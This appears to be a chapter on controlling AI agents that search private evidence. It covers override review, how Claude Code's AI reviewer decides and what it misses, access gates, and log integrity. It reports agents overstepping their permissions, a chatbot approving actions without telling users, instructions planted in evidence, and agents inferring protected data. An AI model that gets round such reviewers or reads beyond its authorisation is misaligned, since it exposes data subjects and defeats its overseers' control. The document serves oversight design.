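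Even when overrides are rare, the review can fail. Australians can put an access code on their national health record, which doctors and pharmacists may override if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office found that only 8.2% of overrides involved a record whose owner had restricted access, so the rest had no restriction to override.

The agency that runs the system asked for a written explanation of every override, but it had no procedure for dealing with the answers. Some healthcare providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. The agency had reported none of these cases to the privacy regulator. Workload is unlikely to be the reason, since there were only 205 overrides across the country in March 2019.

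The regulator later surveyed 300 clinics and pharmacies, all of which had used the override in 2022. According to the OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* (2024), 65% of those that answered the question said they had not used it that year. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs.

Doctors may have only minutes to treat a patient, so hospitals have good reason to make overrides easy. Investigators are seldom in such a hurry, so an override for their agent can be much stricter:

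- Only a person can trigger it, and only for the files that bear on the emergency.
- The access ends within hours.
- The software immediately alerts a named reviewer outside the investigation.
- Until the reviewer accepts the reason, investigators may use what the agent found to help the person in danger, but not as evidence against Maria.

The last rule gives the investigator a reason to make sure the review takes place.

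### Predicting the approver's answer

A model could learn from an approver's past decisions and answer new requests for them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this idea with 205 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share specific data, such as their passport details, to complete a task. They could answer "always" or "never", or decide for that occasion only and have the assistant ask again next time.

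The model predicted each participant's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar participants, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, so a person would still have to answer the rest.

The 85.1% is also less impressive than it looks. Participants had agreed to share the data in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions that Wu and colleagues used, so always predicting agreement would have been right 69% of the time. The model wrongly predicted agreement for 15.2% of refusals. The test also left out every decision in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again, and those are probably the hardest to predict.

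Predictions are much worse without a record of past decisions. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, gave nine models information about people's experience with AI, their views on privacy and, in some cases, their age and education. The best model correctly predicted 40.4% of people's answers to questions about sharing data. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this was a harder test than predicting yes or no. But the models did only about three percentage points worse on average when they were given no information about the person, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

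For investigations, the main problem is that these people were deciding about their own data. A model in Maria's case would learn from the investigator or a company lawyer, who wouldn't bear the consequences of its mistakes.

Even a model that perfectly predicted an approver's decisions would reproduce the approver's bad habits. In the study by Wu and colleagues, nearly all participants agreed at least once to share data that the task didn't require. If a lawyer approves 97% of requests without reading them, a model that learns from the lawyer will do much the same.

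Prediction could be more useful for checking the approver's decisions. Suppose the lawyer normally refuses access to family messages but approves access to one late on a Friday. The software could prompt the lawyer to look again before the agent opens the message. The lawyer would still make the decision, and a wrong prediction would take up only a minute or so of their time.

### How Claude Code's AI reviewer decides

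An AI reviewer judges the request instead of predicting a person's answer. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often offered AI review as the only alternative to constant prompts, and that users could see little of how it worked. When the researchers chose "Needs approval" in Claude's chatbot, it sometimes approved an action itself without telling them. ChatGPT's chat mode asked them to approve every action that needed permission and gave them no way to agree in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser.

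Michael and Roesner identified three aims in the 21 proposed systems: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and predictable enforcement by software that doesn't rely on an AI's judgement. Each system addressed at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three.

The AI reviewer in Claude Code is unusually well documented. It is part of "auto mode", and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new sessions in recent versions start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles each action:

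1. Ordinary software allows the agent to read and search files, and to do anything covered by the user's narrower standing rules. It sets aside rules that are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.
2. The software also allows edits inside the project folder.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and the use of outside tools, go to a second Claude model, the reviewer. It makes a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking.
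4. If the quick check objects, the reviewer reasons about the action at greater length and makes a final decision.
5. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent learns why and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewer sees the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and text that a suspect has planted in a file doesn't reach the reviewer directly.

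In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic reported, particularly because nothing checked the agent's file edits.

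In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly thought the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could just as easily take an investigator's instruction to "check whether Maria was in touch with the competitor" as permission to open her messages with a friend who used to work there.

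The reviewer would also miss many of the steps that matter most to Maria. A request would go to the reviewer if the agent extracted her letters by running a forensic program from the command line, but not if it opened the same letters with Claude Code's file reader. The FBI's filter had the same flaw, because whether a search needed approval depended on which function the analyst used.

The reviewer's standard rules mostly cover destroying data, leaking it, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. An organisation that wanted to protect data subjects would also have to send file reads to the reviewer and write its own rules about personal data.

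### Shared errors and accountability

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers strongly supports AI review. The AI reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it did no worse in long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it had allowed. An organisation whose approvers don't check requests carefully would probably do better with the AI, at least for the kinds of danger it was built to recognise. But Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

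Having a person check the reviewer's decisions may add little, because people seem more likely to miss the commands that the reviewer misses. In the same figures, the testers caught about 15% of the commands that the reviewer caught, but only 5% of those it missed.

An agent and a reviewer built on similar models may share even more errors. Suppose the agent again mistakes Maria's doctor's phone number for the sales director's. A reviewer that reads the agent's explanation may accept the mistake, while one that sees only the command can't tell whose number it is. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its own design. The software could give the reviewer the company's contact list without passing it through the agent. A reviewer from a different developer might also help, but the organisation would have to test whether it makes different mistakes.

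An AI reviewer can't be held responsible for a bad decision. If it wrongly lets the agent read messages between a patient and her doctor, the patient needs a person to complain to, and a court may need someone to question. The organisation should therefore name a person to set the reviewer's rules and take responsibility for its decisions.

Approval by an AI reviewer wouldn't be enough where the law requires independent review, as *Landeck* does for phones, because software that a police force sets up for itself is hardly independent. An AI reviewer can help keep an agent within the limits of a legal authorisation, but it can't replace that authorisation.

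### When to loosen and when to tighten again

An organisation should relax case-by-case approval for one kind of material at a time, and decide beforehand what would make it reverse the change.

| Condition | Loosen approval when | Tighten it again when |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | People have checked many similar decisions and found very few errors | Errors increase, or the organisation changes the model or its rules |
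| Sensitivity | The agent reads metadata or ordinary work documents | It finds intimate or privileged material, or turns to an uninvolved person |
| Reversibility | The software can hold back the results until someone checks them | Results go straight to investigators or to an outside company |
| Sampled review | Someone outside the investigation regularly checks a random sample | The checks fall behind |
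| Automatic expiry | The approval has an end date and a cap on the number of files | The agent reaches either limit |

Once an agent has read private material, only what happens next can be reversed. If the agent wrongly opens a message about Maria's health, the software can still remove it from the agent's notes before the investigator sees it. This limits the harm, but it doesn't justify letting the agent read without restriction.

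Measuring the error rate takes a fair amount of work. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A small company would need to combine decisions from several investigations to reach 300. It would also have to repeat the check after changing the model, because the old results might not apply to the new one.

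Smaller samples can still reveal a serious problem. If 13 of the 260 "work documents" on Maria's laptop are private, a person who checks 30 at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. To avoid exposing more of Maria's private life, the checker should look at the sender and folder name first, and open the file only if these don't show whether it is private. Some errors are serious enough to act on after a single case. If the agent opens a letter from Maria's lawyer under a standing approval for work documents, the software should suspend the approval immediately.

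An AI reviewer could add an extra check to a standing approval. If Anthropic's published error rates of 17% and 0.4% applied to Maria's documents, the reviewer would stop about 11 of the 13 private files and wrongly block about one of the other 247. Those rates come from programming work, so the organisation would have to measure its own error rates before relying on the reviewer.

Someone outside the investigation should decide when to loosen the rules, and neither the agent nor anything in the evidence should be able to loosen them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, if a setting in a project's own files would turn off permission checks, Claude Code starts the session in manual mode instead. Investigators have even more reason to adopt this rule, because the suspect may have written the files the agent is reading.

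## How are the limits enforced, and what follows if the agent reads too much?

Telling an agent what not to read is the simplest way to limit it, but it isn't reliable enough for a legal limit. An investigator could write "Do not open the phone backup" in the instructions for Maria's laptop, and the agent would probably comply. However, there is evidence that instructions change what agents report much more than what they read.

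In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) gave agents 71 tasks in simulated company systems containing some data they weren't supposed to see. With no rules about the data, protected information reached the agent in 55.1% of trials. Six written rules lowered this only to 52.1%, but cut the share of final answers that repeated a protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. A reviewer who saw only those answers would have thought the agents had mostly stayed within their limits.

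When a separate program checked every request and removed protected data from the results, none of that data reached the agents. The agents completed 60.9% of tasks instead of 79.1%, partly because 12 of the tasks asked for things the program was meant to refuse or hold. The researchers work for Redpanda, a software company with its own production version of the program, and the models they tested are no longer current. However, *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) similarly found that three models didn't reliably keep to an explicit list of permitted tools, and that a program outside the model stopped the violations.

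In October 2026 Breitinger and colleagues showed that text planted in evidence can change an agent's conclusions and actions. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had gone beyond the systems they were meant to touch during security tests.

### Limits the agent can't change

To enforce the limits outside the model, someone first has to rewrite the authorisation as rules that software can apply. For Maria's laptop, these might be a list of folders, the dates from 1 January to 31 March, the permitted file types and correspondents, a cap of 400 documents and an end date. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to turn a written policy into such checks automatically. A person should still compare the result with the original, because the software will enforce any mistake, such as a wrong date. Some terms can't be turned into checks. For example, no program can reliably tell whether a message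 is "evidence of the leak", so an approver has to decide those cases.

In the design by Millstone and colleagues, whoever is responsible for the data sets the outer limit, and whoever sets up the agent can only narrow it. An investigation needs the same arrangement, with the warrant or workplace policy as the outer limit.

The separate program, or gate, then stands between the agent and the evidence. When the agent asks for a file, the gate compares the request with the limits and either fetches the file, refuses, or holds the request for an approver. It should check results as well as requests, and it should ignore the agent's own account of the facts, as the gate in *NOMOS* does. For example, it can identify a phone number from the company's contact list instead of relying on what the agent says.

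A gate works only if the agent has no other way in. An agent with administrator access to the machine, like the one in Lee's experiment, could read the disk directly. One precaution is to encrypt the sensitive items in the working copy and keep the keys on a different machine. When an approver allows nine messages, the software releases the keys to only those nine. An agent that gets around the gate would see only encrypted text. This is the least tried of the measures described here. Published designs such as *aiAuthZ* (2026) encrypt the contents of the log, not the evidence.

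Access should also expire, and unanswered requests should lapse, as in Customer Lockbox. But ending access doesn't remove text the agent has already read, so the software should close the agent's session at the same time. Otherwise the old session may still contain data that the investigator thinks the agent can no longer see, as Michael and Roesner found with a folder in one commercial agent.

Finally, the gate records every opening and every refusal.

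An agent can infer protected data even when the gate works. In four of 1,065 trials with the full set of controls, an agent worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched a hidden field and learned about its contents from the number of matches. An agent allowed to count Maria's messages containing the word "clinic" can learn something about her health without opening any of them, so the limits have to cover searches and counts as well as files.

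### Agent-Lock

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* describes a gate called Agent-Lock for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. An agent there might respond to an alert by disconnecting a machine, and disconnecting the wrong one can stop the whole company from working.

Agent-Lock treats the agent as an untrusted adviser. The agent must submit each proposed action in a fixed format that gives the action, its target, the reason, the log entry that supports the reason and a way to undo the action. An ordinary program checks the proposal against the organisation's own records of how critical each machine is, who holds which role, when maintenance is due, what managers have approved and how many disruptive actions the agent has already taken. The program then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person.

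Several of Agent-Lock's rules would suit an investigation. It treats a machine that is missing from the records as one of the most critical. If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, a person has to review them, even if each would be acceptable alone. Every entry in the decision log includes the version of the rules in force at the time.

Addington tested the design on 50 invented incidents, running each five times with GPT-4, now a very old model. Twenty of the incidents represented real threats, and the other 30 were harmless oddities or traps.

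| Result | Agent alone | With Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response to a real threat | 98% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action, harmless oddities | 14% | 0% |
| Harmful or wrong action, traps | 22% | 0% |

The check took 54 milliseconds on average. When Addington switched off the rule that considers where information came from, eight of ten planted instructions got through, compared with none when the rule was on. It isn't clear why the unprotected agent went wrong in only 22% of a set of cases that included these ten. Zero failures in 30 cases that weren't real threats is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. The tests covered only the check on single proposals, not the rules about sequences of actions.

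Agent-Lock limits disruptive actions, such as shutting down a machine or revoking a user's access, but the agent can search the organisation's logs freely. To protect data subjects, an organisation would have to rank data instead of machines. A file that nobody had classified would count as sensitive, and the quota would limit how many personal messages the agent opens instead of how many machines it disconnects. Nobody appears to have tested Agent-Lock in that form.

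### What the log must contain

A log must let a court or auditor reconstruct the search. EU law already requires police systems to log when someone consults personal data, and the log must make it possible to establish why and when they did so and, as far as possible, who they were. The EU's AI Act adds a logging duty for high-risk AI systems, which applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

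Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied a record that is easy to lose, the table linking an agent's labels to documents. An agent may give each document it receives a short label, such as "in-3", and cite the label when it explains what it did. Without the table, a reader can't tell which document the agent is citing.

The researchers took 64 cases from saved runs of an agent in a simulated bank. In one, the agent had read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". Two language models read each log and answered questions about it, including which earlier records contained the account number and which of those the agent had cited. The researchers gave the models the table of labels only some of the time.

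Without the table, the models could not support any answer to the question about citations in 28 of the cases and should have declined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly located the copied details in all 64 cases, but it guessed at a cited source in 26 of the 28, and 22 of those guesses were right. GPT-5.6 Luna made 21 such guesses, and 12 were right. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21.

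The correct guesses are the troubling ones, because comparing the models' answers with the truth would count them as successes. A court needs to know that the agent's finding about Maria rests on a particular file, and a plausible guess can't establish that. Agreement between two models doesn't help much either, since in 11 cases both gave the same correct but unsupported answer. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels, and declined to answer when it couldn't, got every case right. The cases came from only 13 banking tasks and no human investigators took part, so the study doesn't show how often real logs lack the table. Its results are still a good reason to keep the table and to use ordinary software to check citations.

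Together with the earlier requirements, this suggests the following contents.

| What the log records | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| The limits in force, with a version number | Which rules applied at that moment |
| The exact request, including search terms | Whether the approval covered it |
| Who approved it, when, and until when | Whether the approval was valid |
| The result, encrypted, with its hash | What the agent received |
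| The table linking labels to files | Which file a finding rests on |
| Refused requests | Whether the agent then tried another route |
| The order of events, the instructions and the model version | What the agent knew when it took each step |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. This record can show why an agent turned to Maria's brother, but it may repeat the private messages that led the agent to him, so it needs encrypting too. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes an encrypted log that lets the operator disclose individual entries. With *aiAuthZ*, the operator can later make the contents unreadable, and a reviewer can still verify that each decision took place.

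Someone also has to check that the log is true. Many designs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one, to reveal later changes. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's software write false records in 28 runs, either leaving out something the model had said or inventing a sentence. The hash chain passed verification every time, because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs without interference from the researchers.

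People can't reliably detect altered records by reading them carefully. With three people reading each record and the majority deciding, they noticed 37% of the changes that the researchers had made to genuine records. The researchers had more success comparing the agent's record with a second log, kept outside the agent's software, of everything that passed in and out. In a final test, this comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks that the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider could check in this way.

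In an investigation, the gate can write the second log, preferably under a different team's control. Zhao explains why both logs are necessary. One properly recorded opening of a forbidden file disproves the claim that "the agent opened only the nine approved messages", but proving the claim requires evidence that every opening was recorded, which the agent's own log can't provide. Granick wants courts to require query records, which would go to the judge with the list of what police seized.

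### Excluding the evidence

Suppose police have a warrant for Maria's messages from March, but their agent also reads her messages from January. The January messages mention an invoice, and the agent then finds that invoice in a March message, which the warrant allowed it to open.

An American court can exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search, and evidence they found by exploiting that search. The January messages could be excluded as the first kind of evidence and the invoice as the second. But in *United States v. Leon* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court created a good faith exception for evidence obtained by officers who reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid. The Court reasoned that excluding such evidence would do little to deter misconduct.

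The good-faith exception often decides cases about digital searches. In *United States v. Morton*, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, excluded photographs from a phone because police had shown grounds for searching its messages and contacts but not its pictures. The full court reversed that decision because the officers had acted in good faith. Granick argues that such rulings discourage defendants from challenging searches and leave the law undeveloped, since a court can accept the evidence without deciding whether the search was legal.

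*Leon* should help police less when the agent reads more than the warrant allows, such as January's messages under a warrant for March, because the Court assumed in that case that the officers had stayed within their warrant's terms. Police would more likely rely on *Herring v. United States* (2009), in which officers arrested a man because a clerk had failed to remove a cancelled warrant from a computer database. The Court admitted the drugs and gun they found on him. It reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and for some recurring or systemic negligence.

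A police force could describe the agent's overreach as an isolated software error. That would be fairly convincing if a tested access gate had failed once, but much less so if the force had given the agent the whole phone and relied on a written instruction to limit what it read, because there is now evidence that instructions barely reduce what agents read.

In *State v. Mansor*, Oregon's supreme court held that the state should not use information from a computer search if the warrant didn't authorise searching for that information, unless an exception to the warrant requirement applies. This rule avoids arguments about whether the investigator was at fault. Granick considers limits on use an incomplete remedy because they don't help people who are never charged. They also give investigators a reason to find a second, legitimate-looking source for the same evidence and conceal the first.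 An agent could do this without anyone intending it, because it may remember what to look for.

If a private employer's agent reads too much, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, and Maria has to rely on employment, privacy or contract law. European courts are generally less inclined than US courts to exclude evidence automatically. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the trial as a whole was fair, and EU law mostly leaves admissibility to each country. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Prokuratuur* that a criminal court must disregard unlawfully obtained phone records if the defendant can't comment on them effectively, the records concern a field the judges don't know, and they are likely to have a dominant influence on the findings. A defendant who can't see what an agent did may have a good argument under this rule, so European police have their own reason to keep a complete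 log.

### Deletion, notice and privilege

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must promptly erase personal data that it has processed unlawfully, even if no case reaches court. There are exceptions, such as for data needed for legal claims. The EU directive on police data has a similar rule, but police must restrict the data instead of erasing it if they have to keep it as evidence. Maria may need the January messages to prove what the agent read, so erasing everything at once could harm her. A sealed copy, like the one the court allowed in the *Richman* case, preserves that proof while preventing investigators from opening the messages. The duty to erase or restrict data also covers summaries, index entries and notes that contain her personal data.

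If there has been a personal data breach, the organisation must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high, although police may delay telling them, or withhold the information, to protect an investigation.

Not every overreach may count as a breach, because a breach is a failure of security. An agent that gets around its gate seems to cause one. But if an approver wrongly allowed the agent to read the January messages, the reading could be just as unlawful even though security didn't fail. It would still be sensible to tell Maria once that is safe. Under *Landeck* she is entitled to learn why a court authorised access to her phone, and it would be strange if she had less right to know about access that no court authorised.

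If the agent has opened a letter from Maria's lawyer, the investigator shouldn't read the letter, or the log entry containing it, to find out how bad the mistake was. A filter team should do that instead. American rules for civil cases offer a reasonable model. When one side claims privilege over a document it has handed over, the other must promptly return, isolate or destroy it, and may not use it until the claim is resolved. In a criminal case, a court can exclude the letter and may remove prosecutors who have read it. It is less settled whether the court must also exclude evidence that the letter led to.

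An agent is easier to replace than a prosecutor, but only if its replacement doesn't inherit its notes.

### Clearing the agent's memory

As an agent works, it writes summaries, notes and plans, and later reads them back. In a test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), memory software for agents produced 967 memories from 2,795 conversation messages. Deleting a message leaves the memories made from it in place. The deleted text can also survive in unused parts of the database, in search indexes and in backups. One program, mem0, copies the text of each deleted memory into a history table.

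In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used pairs of agents to test whether an agent could still reveal a secret after the original message was deleted. One agent in each pair received an invented secret, and the software summarised its records and then deleted the message. The other agent went through the same steps without receiving the secret. When asked directly, the first agent gave the exact secret in about two-thirds of cases, and the second never did. The summaries were word-for-word copies, so the experiment shows what happens when a copy remains, not how often real agents leave one. In a second experiment, only the secret's separate parts and a rule for joining them remained, yet three small models still reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

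Searching the agent's memory for related entries and deleting them helps only partly. In *MemCut* (2026), 85% to 99% of facts were still recoverable after the software deleted only the message that disclosed them, and 48% to 86% after it also deleted the related entries it found.

Telling the agent to forget is no better. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting Without Restarting* that agents told to forget information always revealed it under six different probes. When the researchers removed the information from its source, the agents never stated it, but in 80% of runs they still acted on a preference that the user had withdrawn. This is the greater danger in an investigation, because an agent that never mentions the lawyer's letter may still use it to decide where to search.

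Yao and colleagues explain why with a simple model. Let *R*ₜ be everything the agent holds after step *t*, including its notes and plans, and let *o*ₜ be what it observes at that step. Then

*R*ₜ = *F*(*R*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where *F* stands for the model and the software around it. Each state depends on the one before. If the forbidden file enters at step τ, everything the agent held before that step is the same as if the file had never existed. Everything from step τ onwards may depend on the file, and without tracing the influence of every word, nobody can certify any of it as clean. In a run of *T* steps, an exact clean-up therefore requires repeating *T* − τ + 1 of them.

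Mulder's investigation of Fred Rocba's computer took 292 tool calls. If the agent had opened a letter from Rocba's lawyer on call 201, the investigator could have restored the agent's state from after call 200, removed the letter from the working copy and repeated the last 92 calls. This requires the software to save the agent's state regularly. The investigator must also discard any notes, drafts and index entries containing the letter's text, including any the software made before the agent opened the letter, such as entries in an index of the whole drive.

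The investigator's instructions can bring the information back. If the agent reported something at step 210 and the investigator replied "look for an invoice", repeating that instruction in the new run would undo the clean-up. The new run should use only instructions written before step 201, or new ones from somebody who hasn't seen the results.

### Showing that a later finding is clean

Suppose the restarted agent finds Maria's March invoice again, this time without the January messages. The prosecution will argue that the messages did not contribute to the second finding.

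American law has a test for whether evidence first found in an illegal search can still be used. In *Murray v. United States* (1988), federal agents illegally entered a warehouse in Boston, saw bales of marijuana, left, and obtained a warrant without mentioning what they had seen. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could be admissible if the warrant was genuinely independent of the illegal entry, which it would not be if the agents had sought it because of what they saw. The courts therefore had to work out what the agents would have done if they had not seen the marijuana, relying mostly on the agents' own accounts.

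An AI agent allows a better test, because an organisation can repeat the search with an agent that has never read the forbidden file. One success isn't conclusive, since language models vary from run to run. If 19 of 20 such runs find the invoice, it is hard to argue that police needed the January messages. If only two do, the first agent probably needed the messages to find it.

The proof by Yao and colleagues assumes that the same inputs always produce the same result, which commercial models don't guarantee. Saleh and colleagues reduced recovery to zero by deleting every summary that came from the secret, but they had a complete record of where each summary came from. The agent's own explanation isn't proof either. Yun and colleagues note that a citation records the source an agent named but doesn't establish what influenced the agent.

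Clean runs also show only what an agent would have found when given a certain instruction, not whether the investigator would have given that instruction without having heard about the invoice. If the investigator has read the January messages, a colleague who hasn't should take over, because a person can't be restored to an earlier state. If the log doesn't show when the agent first opened those messages, there is no clean point to return to, and the search has to start over.
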